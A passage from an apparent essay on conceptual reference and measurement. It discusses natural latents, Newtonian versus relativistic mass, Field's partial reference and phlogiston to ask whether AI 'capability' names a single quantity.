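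People who disagree about whether a channel works at all arguably do not nearly agree in any ordinary sense, and Wentworth concedes that another measure of distance might be better. He later proved a bound for one way of constructing the latents, but calls the bound mediocre. The discussion under *Natural latents*, the post that announced the 2025 paper, also includes a warning that anyone who applies the theory directly to language models is probably very confused. For now the theorem is more useful as a standard for what "the same quantity" should mean than as a procedure to run on benchmark scores.

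### When there is no single referent

Two measures can agree for centuries before anyone discovers that they come apart. In Newton's physics, an object's mass is the same for every observer, and its mass times its velocity is its momentum. In relativity no quantity does both jobs. Proper mass is the same for every observer. Relativistic mass, which gives the momentum when multiplied by velocity, is

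proper mass / √(1 − v²/c²)

where v is the object's speed and c the speed of light. For a car on a motorway the two masses differ by about one part in 200 trillion, so no Newtonian could have noticed. At 60 percent of the speed of light they differ by a quarter.

Philosophers disagree about what the Newtonians' word "mass" referred to. *Meaning spaces* discusses a passage in which Thomas Kuhn argued that the laws physicists derive from relativity for slow objects only look like Newton's, because their terms no longer refer to the same things. *The Newtonian Limit* argues that "mass" still refers to what it did for the Newtonians, because mass is a property of an object that doesn't depend on the object's motion.

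Hartry Field took a different view in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that there is no fact about which of the two masses Newtonians meant, and that their word "mass" partially referred to both. One can then count a Newtonian's sentence as true if it is true of both masses, false if false of both, and otherwise neither.

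The same thing can happen to words about AI. When language models answered immediately, what a model could do in a single pass was nearly the same as what it could do with hours to think, so people had no reason to say which they meant by "capable". A model that beats another in both respects is more capable, but if each wins in one respect, people can't tell from the older use of the word which one is more capable.

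A term can also pass several tests and still refer to nothing. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. Charcoal burns away almost completely, so they concluded that it was rich in phlogiston. When they heated charcoal with the powder left by a burnt metal, the metal came back, as if the charcoal had replaced the phlogiston lost in burning. Two different methods, one of them an intervention, therefore gave consistent results. But metals get heavier when they burn, which is hard to explain if they are losing something. Antoine Lavoisier explained the added weight by proposing that they take in oxygen from the air.

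No substance fits the chemists' description of phlogiston or comes close enough to filling its role in their theory. The case is harder for the causal account. The chemists' samples were fires, and what fires have in common is that something combines with oxygen, but hardly anyone would conclude that "phlogiston" named oxygen.

In *Structural correspondence, indirect reference, and partial truth*, Schurz (2011) argues that when one successful theory replaces another, the expressions that made the old theory successful usually correspond to something in the new one. For example, "gives off phlogiston" refers to roughly the same events as "combines with oxygen". The chemists who called charcoal rich in phlogiston had therefore learned something true about it, namely that it can turn metal oxides back into metal.
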